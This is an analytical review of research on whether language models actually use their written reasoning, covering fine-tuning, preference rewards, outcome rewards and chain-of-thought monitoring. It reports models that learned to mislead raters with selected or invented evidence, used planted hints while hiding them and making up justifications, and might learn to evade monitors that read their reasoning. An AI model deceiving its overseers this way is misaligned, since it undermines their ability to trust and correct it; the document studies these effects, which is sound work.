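Paul and colleagues used causal mediation to test models that answered questions after being given reasoning written by GPT-4. The indirect effect measures how much the answer depends on that reasoning. On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, it was 21.2 points for the base model Mistral-7B and 31.6 for its instruction-tuned version. On grade-school mathematics, it rose from 25.1 to 35.5. But the direct effect, which measures how much the answer depends on the question apart from the reasoning, also rose, from 17.9 to 31.9 points on the yes-or-no questions. Instruction tuning may have strengthened both routes, but both effects are differences in accuracy, and a model that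 answers better has more accuracy to lose when either the question or the reasoning changes.

In a closer comparison, Paul and colleagues fine-tuned small models with and without written reasoning. The indirect effect on the same yes-or-no questions was 19.4 points without the reasoning and 32.2 with it. On multiple-choice tasks, though, they noticed that the reasoning in the training data often contained the answer and that the model learned to copy it. Such a model uses its reasoning text, but perhaps only the sentence that states the answer, so corrupting an earlier step might have little effect.

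### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from question difficulty, because SFT does little to make a model's answer depend on its reasoning steps when the model can already answer directly. The instruction-tuned models whose answers barely changed were mostly tested on questions they could answer directly. On the graduate-level science questions, where they did much worse, their confidence shifted more during the reasoning.

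The source of the reasoning also differs. R1 wrote its solutions by working towards an answer, so they contain the steps a model needs when it doesn't already have the answer. Reasoning written backwards from a finished reply may omit those steps. Nobody has yet isolated this factor by training identical student models on solved, filtered and answer-visible solutions to the same questions, then corrupting each student's own reasoning.

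The information available to the model when it predicts the answer may matter most. Only the small part of the loss that falls on the answer tokens trains the model to use the reasoning, and that incentive disappears if the model can get the answer more easily from the prompt or a good direct guess. A developer who wants the model to depend on its reasoning can therefore supply examples in which guessing directly gives the wrong answer.

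### Training the written route on purpose

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a stronger model's ordinary solutions, keep those with right answers, and make three altered copies of each. The first keeps the question but replaces the reasoning and answer with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, and that answer. The second keeps the reasoning and right answer but adds a misleading remark to the question, saying that an MIT professor believes some other answer. The third removes the question. On the altered copies, they train only on the answer tokens, so that the model learns to follow the given reasoning but not to write bad reasoning.

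In the triangle example, the first kind of copy would give 33 as the answer after a written hypotenuse of 16, which favours the network that adds up the written sides. If each question appears equally often with two different answers, a model that doesn't use the reasoning can't get its loss on the answer below 0.693 nats, while one that uses it can get close to 0.

The method also uses a mask that requires no training. When the model writes its answer, the mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the question, though they can still attend to the answer options. Like the block that Jia and colleagues used during training, the mask closes only the shortest form of the direct route from question to answer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

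A single score combined four measures of dependence on the reasoning. Across three models and four sets of questions, CASE scored highest every time, on average 37 per cent above the best competing method, with about the same accuracy. The table shows the separate results for training and masking, which are more revealing, for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The last three columns give the percentage of answers that changed after each edit.

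| Version | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning replaced by dots | Reasoning for another answer | Different question, same reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 86.2 | 13.6 | 97.2 | 32.4 |
| Training only | 88.8 | 14.0 | 99.8 | 18.8 |
| Mask only | 84.4 | 56.0 | 97.8 | 2.8 |
| Both | 86.8 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 0.8 |

Training alone made the model less likely to change its answer when only the question changed, so it weakened the direct route when the question and the reasoning conflicted. It had almost no effect on the test with dots. The large rise in changed answers on that test came from the mask and was nearly guaranteed, because a model that can see neither the question nor any reasoning has to guess. On four-option questions, random guessing would change about three-quarters of the answers.

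When given reasoning for a different answer, the untuned model adopted that answer 97 per cent of the time, but when the reasoning was removed, it kept its own answer in 86 per cent of cases. The first test suggests that the model depends almost completely on its reasoning text, while the second suggests that it hardly depends on it. Both results make sense if the model uses the reasoning when it is present and otherwise computes the answer directly from the question.

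Fine-tuning can widen this gap. On the yes-or-no questions, training alone raised Llama's accuracy from 60.8 to 71.8 per cent. The share of answers that followed altered reasoning rose from 61.2 to 99.2 per cent, but the share that changed when dots replaced the reasoning fell from 70.8 to 32.6 per cent. Guessing would change only half of the answers, so the dots must have disturbed the untuned model in some other way too. For Qwen3-8B, the share that changed with dots fell from 92.6 to 37.4 per cent after plain SFT on reasoning selected for faithfulness, while accuracy rose by more than five points. Both models apparently learned from the worked solutions to answer better without their reasoning, even though Llama also learned to follow its reasoning more closely.

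## What happens when training rewards reasoning that looks good?

After SFT, developers often train a model on judgements about which of its responses is better. The people or models judging can read the text but can't see the computation behind it, so this training favours reasoning that looks good, whether or not the answer came from it. The training doesn't specifically favour decoupled reasoning, and experiments so far give only weak evidence that it causes decoupling.

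### From pairwise choices to a reward

A rater sees a question q and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score s and assumes that raters pick y₁ with probability

exp s(q, y₁) / (exp s(q, y₁) + exp s(q, y₂))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If raters pick y₁ three times out of four, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. This model can then score responses that nobody has rated.

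The language model next learns to write high-scoring responses without moving too far from its starting point. If p₀ is the starting model and β is the price of moving away from it, the ideal result writes each response with probability proportional to

p₀(y | q) · exp(s(q, y) / β)

A score difference of ln 3 triples the odds of y₁ against y₂ when β = 1 and multiplies them by nine when β = 0.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to produce the same result but trains directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model.

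### What the rater can't see

The score depends only on the question and the text. In the triangle example, network A uses the sides it has written and network B ignores them. If both write the same correct derivation, they earn the same reward.

A and B earn different rewards only when they write different things. For example, if both mistakenly write a hypotenuse of 16, A uses it and answers 33, while B still answers 30. A rater who checks only the final answer prefers B, whose answer is decoupled from the slip. A rater who follows the working line by line may prefer A, because its answer follows from what it wrote, or may dislike both. So a preference reward can push towards either route, depending on what raters check.

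Both raters would prefer a response that gives 13 throughout, and either network can learn to write one. Training network B to do so would remove the visible contradiction without changing how the network finds the answer. A preference reward can therefore hide decoupled reasoning even if it doesn't create any.

The reward also does little to train a model to work out its answer in the written reasoning when a convincing explanation is easier to write than a real derivation. A model that already has an answer can earn a high score by defending it well, though the reward does not penalise deriving the answer in the text.

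### Which text do graders read?

An ordinary chatbot response shows the user its reasoning, so a rater who judges the response also judges the explanation. Developers still use such judgements. Anthropic, for example, writes that its training data may include human preference labels.

Reasoning models write a separate chain of thought before the visible answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to do this at length, according to their system card. A developer can let a grader read both the reasoning and the answer, or only the answer. DeepSeek did some of each with its R1 model, according to its 2025 report. The reward for helpfulness was based only on the final summary, while the reward for harmlessness also covered the reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less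 accurate.

A process reward model scores each step for correctness instead of judging the whole response. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written mathematics solutions. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and these probabilities are multiplied to score the solution. A solution with three steps at 0.95 each scores 0.86. If one of those steps gives a wrong hypotenuse and gets 0.05 instead, the solution's score falls to 0.05, even if the final answer is right. Lightman and colleagues used these scores to choose among many attempts at competition problems, and picked a correct attempt 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained only on final answers.

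A process reward is stricter than a rater's general impression, but it still depends only on the text, so a correct derivation that the network never used gets the full reward. It is unclear how much developers use such rewards on long hidden reasoning. DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 but dropped them because it found steps hard to define and label, and because the model could learn to exploit the scorer.

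### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Penalising the content of a model's reasoning can change the text without changing the model's behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitors that read it.

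Developers have not always followed this recommendation. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally read the chain of thought during part of the training of several models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that disclosure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the responses. Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale, in 8 per cent of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that an earlier, smaller error of this kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

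OpenAI argued that the accident did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a test of how well monitors could read the models' reasoning gave steady results during training. The reviewer mostly agreed, but noted that these averages could miss a rare effect. If a model admitted to a dangerous goal in one response in a thousand, and the grader penalized only those responses, about 15 responses in a million would be affected (the review's figure is ten times too high because of a multiplication error). In a very large training run, that might still be enough to teach the model to stop admitting the goal.

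Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it either. Suppose the score s depends only on the question q and the visible answer a, and the model writes hidden reasoning r first. The average update in basic reinforcement learning is then proportional to the average of

s(q, a) · (∇ log p(r | q) + ∇ log p(a | q, r))

where ∇ is the change to the network that most increases what follows it. The first term makes the reasoning itself more likely whenever the answer scores well, although no grader has read it. Training therefore favours whatever reasoning tends to come before attractive answers. The same network also writes both texts, so a habit it learns in its answers, such as sounding certain, may carry over to its reasoning.

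This argument shows that an effect is possible but does not establish its size. Redwood Research reports that researchers have observed rewards on outputs changing the chain of thought, and considers it very plausible that this matters more than the small amount of accidental grading. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that hidden reasoning may still contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor.

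OpenAI's monitoring measure is based on whether someone reading the reasoning can predict what the model will do. A model could still score well without using its reasoning to produce the answer, because post-hoc reasoning can be accurate.

### A comparison before and after preference tuning

The most direct evidence on preference tuning and decoupling comes from tests on versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the first analysis, and *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extends it.

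Fu and colleagues estimate the effect of reasoning on the answer by keeping the instruction fixed and corrupting the reasoning. For mathematics problems, they replace the numbers with random digits, and for logic problems, they negate the last third of the statements. They estimate the effect of the instruction by keeping the reasoning fixed and adding a remark such as "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. They then divide the drop in accuracy by the largest possible drop to compare models of different ability.

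On grade-school word problems, corrupted reasoning cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 74.2 to 1.8 per cent. On additions of long numbers, corrupted reasoning cut accuracy only from 78.2 to 76.4 per cent, while the misleading remark cut it to 22.8 per cent. The model evidently did not compute the sums from the digits in its written working.

The table's Mistral-7B figures are averages over six tasks: two in arithmetic, one in word problems and three in logic. The relative effects come from Fu and colleagues, and the absolute effects from Bao and colleagues, who also counted changes in accuracy after supplying correct reasoning or rewording the instruction.

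| Version | Reasoning, relative (%) | Reasoning, absolute | Instruction, relative (%) | Instruction, absolute | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.9 | 0.204 | 36.9 | 0.111 | 31.3 |
| After SFT | 32.4 | 0.179 | 39.4 | 0.156 | 30.0 |
| After SFT and DPO | 30.1 | 0.138 | 19.7 | 0.066 | 27.5 |

SFT weakened the link from reasoning to answer and made the model easier to sway through the instruction. DPO then made the model much harder to sway but weakened the link further, to 0.138 on the absolute measure. Fu and colleagues also give 0.138 as the relative effect in their text, but their table lists 30.1 per cent. They describe the result as a trade-off, in which preference tuning suppresses some real reasoning along with irrelevant influences.

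The results for individual tasks make that interpretation hard to defend. On the relative measure, the reasoning effect fell by only 2.3 points between SFT and DPO, and multiplication accounts for all of that decline. The effect on multiplication dropped from 92.3 to 60.0 per cent, while the effect on two of the logic tasks rose. The 60.0 per cent effect is not statistically significant. With 500 questions, an effect that large could miss significance only if the model had very few correct answers to begin with.

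Similarly, most of the fall in the average relative instruction effect comes from addition, where the effect went from 100 per cent after SFT to zero after DPO. This accounts for 16.7 of the 19.7 points by which the average fell. The absolute effect on addition hardly changed, going from 0.021 to 0.022. DPO also lowered the average absolute effect, but mainly through ProofWriter, a logic task where the relative effect barely moved.

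The instruction effect can also shrink without the direct route from question to answer getting weaker. The experimenters changed the wording around the question and added misleading remarks, but never changed the question. A model that answers straight from the question, ignoring both the remark and its own reasoning, would score near zero on both measures. After DPO, Mistral-7B showed no significant effect of either kind on four of the six tasks. Fu and colleagues associate this pattern with memorised answers, but poor guessing seems at least as likely for a model that is right about a quarter of the time.

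The result also comes from only one training recipe. The tuned versions are the Zephyr models, and their DPO stage used GPT-4's ratings of chat responses, not the judgements of people who had checked the reasoning. Other comparisons gave different results. Paul and colleagues found a larger effect of reasoning in an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B than in the base model, although they supplied reasoning written by GPT-4. Xin found no consistent difference between base and post-trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters. It remains unclear whether preference tuning generally weakens the effect of written reasoning on the answer, and we can infer little from these results about much larger models trained mostly by other methods.

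### Does looking good usually mean being right?

Rewarding plausible reasoning may mostly reward correct reasoning, if a correct derivation is usually also the most convincing one. This is especially likely in mathematics, where raters can see a false step on the page. In that case, a model that needs written steps to get a problem right gains by writing them and using them.

How far this holds depends on how well the rater can check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge computer programs or answers to questions about long passages. Training on preference-style rewards made the model better at convincing these people, but not at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the passages and 18.3 per cent on the programs. On the passages, the model had learned to defend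 wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

Those defences read like post-hoc reasoning, but Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the model's answers depended on them. A model might instead select its evidence first and be misled by it. The study does show that training can separate plausibility from correctness, at least when raters are short of time.

Developers can try to reconnect the reasoning text to the answer computation by training for legibility, which means rewarding solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model to write solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the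 verifier accepted. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Rewarding legibility made correct work easier to check only because the reward also required the work to be correct. When the reward required incorrect work instead, the same pressure to convince the verifier made errors harder for people to spot. In both roles, the verifier had no information about how the model had reached its answer.

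Later work on reasoning models suggests that a model can also use reasoning that looks bad. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote partly unreadable reasoning but gave clear answers. When he made a model answer using only the readable parts, accuracy fell by about half. Removing text may disrupt a model for other reasons, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing useful reasoning. But if the unreadable parts did help, a preference reward applied to the reasoning would have discouraged text that the model was using.

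## Does rewarding correct answers make the model use its reasoning?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, but it can still push a model to use its reasoning. If some reasoning texts lead to right answers more often than others, training makes those texts more likely. This effect weakens as the model gets better at answering directly from the question. In experiments, outcome rewards have made models depend more on their reasoning for some tasks and less for others.

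### How the reward reaches the reasoning

The argument here follows from the training rule, not from experiments. The reward R is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers usually subtract R̄, the model's average reward on that question, and call the difference the advantage. As with a preference reward, the average update is then proportional to the average of

(R − R̄) · (∇ log p(r | q) + ∇ log p(a | q, r))

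The part with p(r | q) changes which reasoning the model writes. For any particular text r, averaging over the answers that might follow it gives the text's expected advantage:

A(r) = accuracy after writing r − average accuracy on the question

Suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time whatever reasoning it writes. Then A(r) is zero for every text, and a careful derivation gets the same average reward as nonsense.

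Now suppose half of the model's texts are good and lead to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, while the other half are bad and lead to it 20 per cent of the time. Average accuracy is 50 per cent, so good texts have an advantage of +0.30 and bad texts have an advantage of −0.30. Training therefore makes the good texts more common.

Meanwhile, the part with p(a | q, r) raises the probability of the right answer through any computation available to the network, including the direct route. If the direct route improves until accuracy is 90 per cent after a good text and 85 per cent after a bad one, the advantages shrink to +0.025 and −0.025. The pressure towards good reasoning is then a twelfth of what it was, even if half the texts are still bad. How good the reasoning becomes therefore depends partly on whether the text or the direct route improves faster.

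*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a paper from 2025, makes a more optimistic argument from almost the same formula. It concerns GRPO, a common training algorithm that also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards among several responses to one question. If a share p of the reasoning is correct, and accuracy is α after correct reasoning and β after incorrect reasoning, the paper's theorem gives correct reasoning an expected advantage of

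(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α exceeds β, so training favours correct reasoning. In the example, the value is 0.60 at first and 0.076 once the direct route has improved, so dividing by σ softens the decline without preventing it. A strong direct route brings β close to α, because the model then answers correctly even after faulty reasoning.

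The outcome reward can also train the network to ignore its own text. In the triangle example, when the written hypotenuse is 16, network A uses it, answers 33 and receives no reward, while network B ignores it and receives the full reward. As with the next-token loss, using the text helps only when it predicts the answer better than the direct guess does. Here, however, the model wrote the text itself.

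Training can change text that plays no part in the answer. With only a few responses per question, some text will precede right answers by luck, and training reinforces it anyway. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that because the whole response shares one advantage, text written after the model has reached its answer gets the same reinforcement as the reasoning that led there. Among the responses it analyses, successful ones contained more checking and revisiting of an answer already found. An outcome reward can thus add text that comes too late to affect the answer.

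### Penalties for drift and for length

Developers often add two penalties to the reward, and the same kind of derivation shows how they could affect reasoning text that the answer doesn't depend on. The first, also used in preference training, penalises moving away from the starting model. Under this penalty, the optimal trained model reweights the starting model's responses by their reward alone. If the right answer is equally likely after every reasoning text, this reweighting leaves each text's probability unchanged. A model that learned from human explanations would therefore keep producing explanations, even if its answers never depended on them.

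A length penalty also discourages unused text. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each token subtracts 0.001, so 200 tokens of reasoning subtract 0.2. If the reasoning raises accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent, it adds 0.6 to the average score and is worth writing. If it raises accuracy only from 85 to 90 per cent, it adds 0.05, and the model scores higher without it. But the penalty also favours doing calculations inside the network instead of in the text wherever this lowers accuracy only slightly, so shorter reasoning isn't necessarily a fuller record of how the model reached its answer.

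*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites Fatemi and colleagues, who found that a second stage of reinforcement learning shortened derivations without reducing accuracy. The model evidently didn't need all the text in its longer derivations, but the part it dropped may have been repetition rather than reasoning that had no effect on its answers.

### When correct steps have an advantage

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove results about a simplified model that picks one of several fixed operations at each step. A verifier checks only the final result. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio, ρ, as the probability of success if the model picks that operation, divided by the probability of success if it picks something else. They show that the expected change in the model's preference for the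 operation is proportional to

P(picked | success) · (1 − P(picked)) · (1 − 1/ρ)

This equals P(picked) · A / (average success rate), where A is the advantage defined above. So in both derivations, an operation becomes more likely only if picking it raises the chance of success. The formula divides by the success rate because Barzilai and colleagues train only on successful responses. In the earlier example, ρ falls from 4 to about 1.06 as the direct route improves.

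Their main positive theorem assumes that, at every step, the correct operation has a ratio above 1 by some fixed margin and every wrong one has a ratio below 1. Training then finds the correct sequence, and the number of updates grows only with the square of the number of steps. Such a margin exists if, for example, each wrong step lowers the chance of success by a constant factor. If each wrong step halves it, the ratio for the correct operation is at least 2.

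On some problems, the margin is almost zero. Suppose the model must multiply an unknown subset of 20 numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. Any wrong subset still gives the right product half the time, so a correct choice at one step helps only if the choices at all the other steps are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin is one in 524,288.

The outcome can also depend on the starting model. In another of their examples, the model picks 1 or 2 twice. Picking 1 both times always succeeds, picking 2 both times succeeds on half the questions, and mixed picks always fail. If the model starts out picking 1 with probability p each time, then picking 1 first succeeds with probability p, and picking 2 first succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Picking 1 first is therefore better only if p is more than a third. If p starts below a third, training drives the model towards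 picking 2 every time, and its accuracy stays at 50 per cent.

These theorems describe which steps a model learns to write when its answer depends on them. Barzilai and colleagues assume that no single operation can solve the whole problem, which excludes cases where the model could compute the answer directly. Their positive result therefore holds under nearly the best conditions for learning to reason well, and even then a weak starting model can miss the correct steps.

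### Forty tasks trained on outcome rewards

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what this training does to small models. Their main measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a form of truncation test. They cut the reasoning after each token k and record the probability p_k that the model gives to its own final answer at that point. They then compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

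CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token onwards, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 bits.

For the other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), Yu and colleagues deleted any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because reasoning can pass with steps missing. SR also can't show whether the network used a sound derivation, which CIR is meant to test.

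They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 puzzle tasks from the ReasoningGym collection, including sudoku, matrix manipulation, geometry and letter counting. Each task had its own training run, with 20,000 examples and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per response. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that the model was about as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it.

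CIR therefore didn't fall on the other 21 tasks, and the title's "do not guarantee" is a fair summary. A task's starting score partly predicted its final one, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Tasks that started low on both measures rarely improved.

The low-scoring reasoning often reads like the introduction to a solution. Given a small sudoku, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by checking each row, column and square, then gave a completed grid. On another number puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

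To test whether the reasoning had helped, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly, but on the remaining tasks it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than CIR alone because it covers whole training runs and doesn't interrupt the model mid-sentence. It also fits the derivation, since text that doesn't improve accuracy has no advantage for training to reinforce.

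Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, though they can also rise with smaller gains. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11 to 56 per cent, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not significantly with gains in CIR.

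Even where the measures improved, the reasoning was not always sound. One MATH problem is to find the area between the graphs of y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3, which is a square with an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues show a response in which the trained model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and so also gets 4.5. The match may be a coincidence, or the model may have fitted the dimensions to an answer it already had. In either case, the response receives the same outcome reward as a correct derivation.

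### Expert examples and extra rewards

For at least some of these tasks, low CIR can't be explained entirely by the model's ability to solve them without written steps. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning from between 2 and 512 of these solutions, leaving out the answers. Approximate averages at the end of training were as follows:

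| Expert solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without the expert solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63 per cent with larger sets of them. So written steps could have helped on these tasks, but outcome rewards alone had not led the model to write them. An advantage compares only texts that the model produces. If they are all vague plans, none leads to much better answers than the others, so training has no clearly better text to reinforce. The expert solutions also taught the model how to do the tasks, so they may have improved accuracy in other ways.

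The other remedy was to add CIR or SR directly to the reward. Adding either one generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model might earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

A CIR reward has a different weakness. It favors a low probability of the answer early in the reasoning, so a model could earn it by holding back an answer it has already computed. The rise in SR suggests that the models did more than hold back answers, since a reader could also get more from the text. But models trained with the extra rewards didn't always write reasoning that made sense. In one published example, a model trained with the CIR reward was asked to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate.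 It filled two lists with what look like arbitrary numbers and answered 557.

### Does an early, confident answer prove non-use?

Yu and colleagues infer from a CIR near zero that the answer is effectively fixed before the model starts to reason. But as with any truncation test, a low score shows only that the model can reach its answer without the rest of its text. The model may still use that text when it is present.

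CIR can also be low because the model is never confident. If the reasoning text raises the probability of the model's answer from 0.02 to 0.10, the answer becomes five times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.02 bits. This could matter on tasks where the model is right less than a third of the time.

*CRoS* (2026) argues that deleting steps or inserting errors changes the information available to the model, so a high score, where the answer often changes, may reflect that rather than reliance on the original steps. It proposes shuffling the steps and checking whether the original answer becomes less likely. Shuffling keeps every step in the text, but it can miss reliance on steps whose order doesn't matter.

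The choice of models and tasks also limits the result. Yu and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model and chose tasks it already got right some of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, SR generally improved during training, although CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. Qwen models may also be unusual. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) cites work in which even random rewards recovered most of the accuracy gain on them, so a higher score needn't mean the model has learned a new way to reason. But Llama 3.2-3B also ended with low CIR and SR on many tasks, so the pattern isn't limited to Qwen. We can't tell from these results what outcome rewards do to the largest models on problems that take people hours.

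### Rating photographs

A study of image quality ratings shows that a model can use its reasoning text without needing it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text, to rate how good a picture looks, a task with no exact right answer. One version of the training rewarded scores close to the average human rating, and another rewarded putting pairs of images in the same order as people did. In both, the model wrote reasoning before its score.

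After training, Li and colleagues kept the image fixed and replaced the reasoning with either filler or reasoning the same model had written about a different image ("swapped"). The table gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Own reasoning | Filler | Swapped: match with the image shown | Swapped: match with the image described |
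|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 0.601 | 0.651 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| 7B, rewarded for scores | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| 7B, rewarded for order | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32B before training | 0.576 | 0.593 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| 32B, rewarded for scores | 0.819 | 0.806 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

Before training, both models almost always followed the reasoning when it described the wrong image, but they answered slightly more accurately with filler than with their own reasoning. As with the untuned Llama model that Wang and colleagues tested, the reasoning affected their answers but did not make them more accurate.

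Training made the ratings much better and the models less dependent on the text. The 7B models learned to follow the image they were shown, while the 32B model still followed the text more than the image. This fits the two-signal example, because a network that has learned to judge images well can guess more reliably from the image than from the text.

The reasoning also improved. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained 7B model the reasoning of the version rewarded for scores, its correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876. But the trained version did nearly as well with the untrained model's reasoning (0.879) as with its own (0.893). At 32B, giving the trained model the untrained model's reasoning lowered its correlation from 0.819 to 0.659, so the larger model still relied substantially on its text. A model can thus learn to write more informative reasoning while relying on it less. The advantage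 derivation allows for this if the text improves early, while the model still depends on it, and the direct route catches up later. Li and colleagues compared models only before and after training, so they can't confirm that order.

They also showed that an outcome reward readily strengthens a shortcut. They added a sentence to each prompt that described the image's source as good or bad, and matched it to the human ratings on about 90 per cent of the training images. When the sentences also matched the ratings in the test, the trained model's correlation was 0.881. When they reversed the sentences, it fell to −0.027. A control model trained with randomly assigned sentences stayed at about 0.82 in both tests. Even a meaningless letter, A or B, had a small effect of the same kind. The reward reinforces whatever in the prompt predicts the right score, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

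People can judge a photograph at a glance, and perhaps these networks can too, so this task makes it easier to answer without using the reasoning text. A network has less opportunity to do that in a long calculation.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, would mention hints planted in their questions. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent, averaged over the types of hint. One type told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and then gave the answer. Claude mentioned this type 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Reasoning that left out a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

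Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models made little use of their reasoning on these questions. If so, rewarding correct answers on harder problems might teach a model to use its reasoning more, and the model might then disclose more of what had influenced it. They tested this by training an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The disclosure rate at first rose by 63 per cent relative to its starting value on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 41 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on GPQA, despite much more training.

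The advantage derivation gives one reason to expect a plateau. A sentence such as "the professor says B" earns a reward only if writing it makes the right answer more likely. A model that has processed the hint can pick B without that sentence, so the reward doesn't favour including it. Any rise in disclosure would then be a side effect of learning to write longer or more detailed reasoning.

In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models learned to do so more than 99 per cent of the time, which removed most doubt that they were using the hints. Yet in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of cases, and they often made up a justification for the wrong answer.

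Zaman and Srivastava reply that a hint can act through the written steps without appearing in them, as their test with dots suggested. They measure this more directly with two comparisons. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with a hint, and c_h the reasoning the model writes for that version. With p as the probability of the hinted answer:

- direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
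- indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

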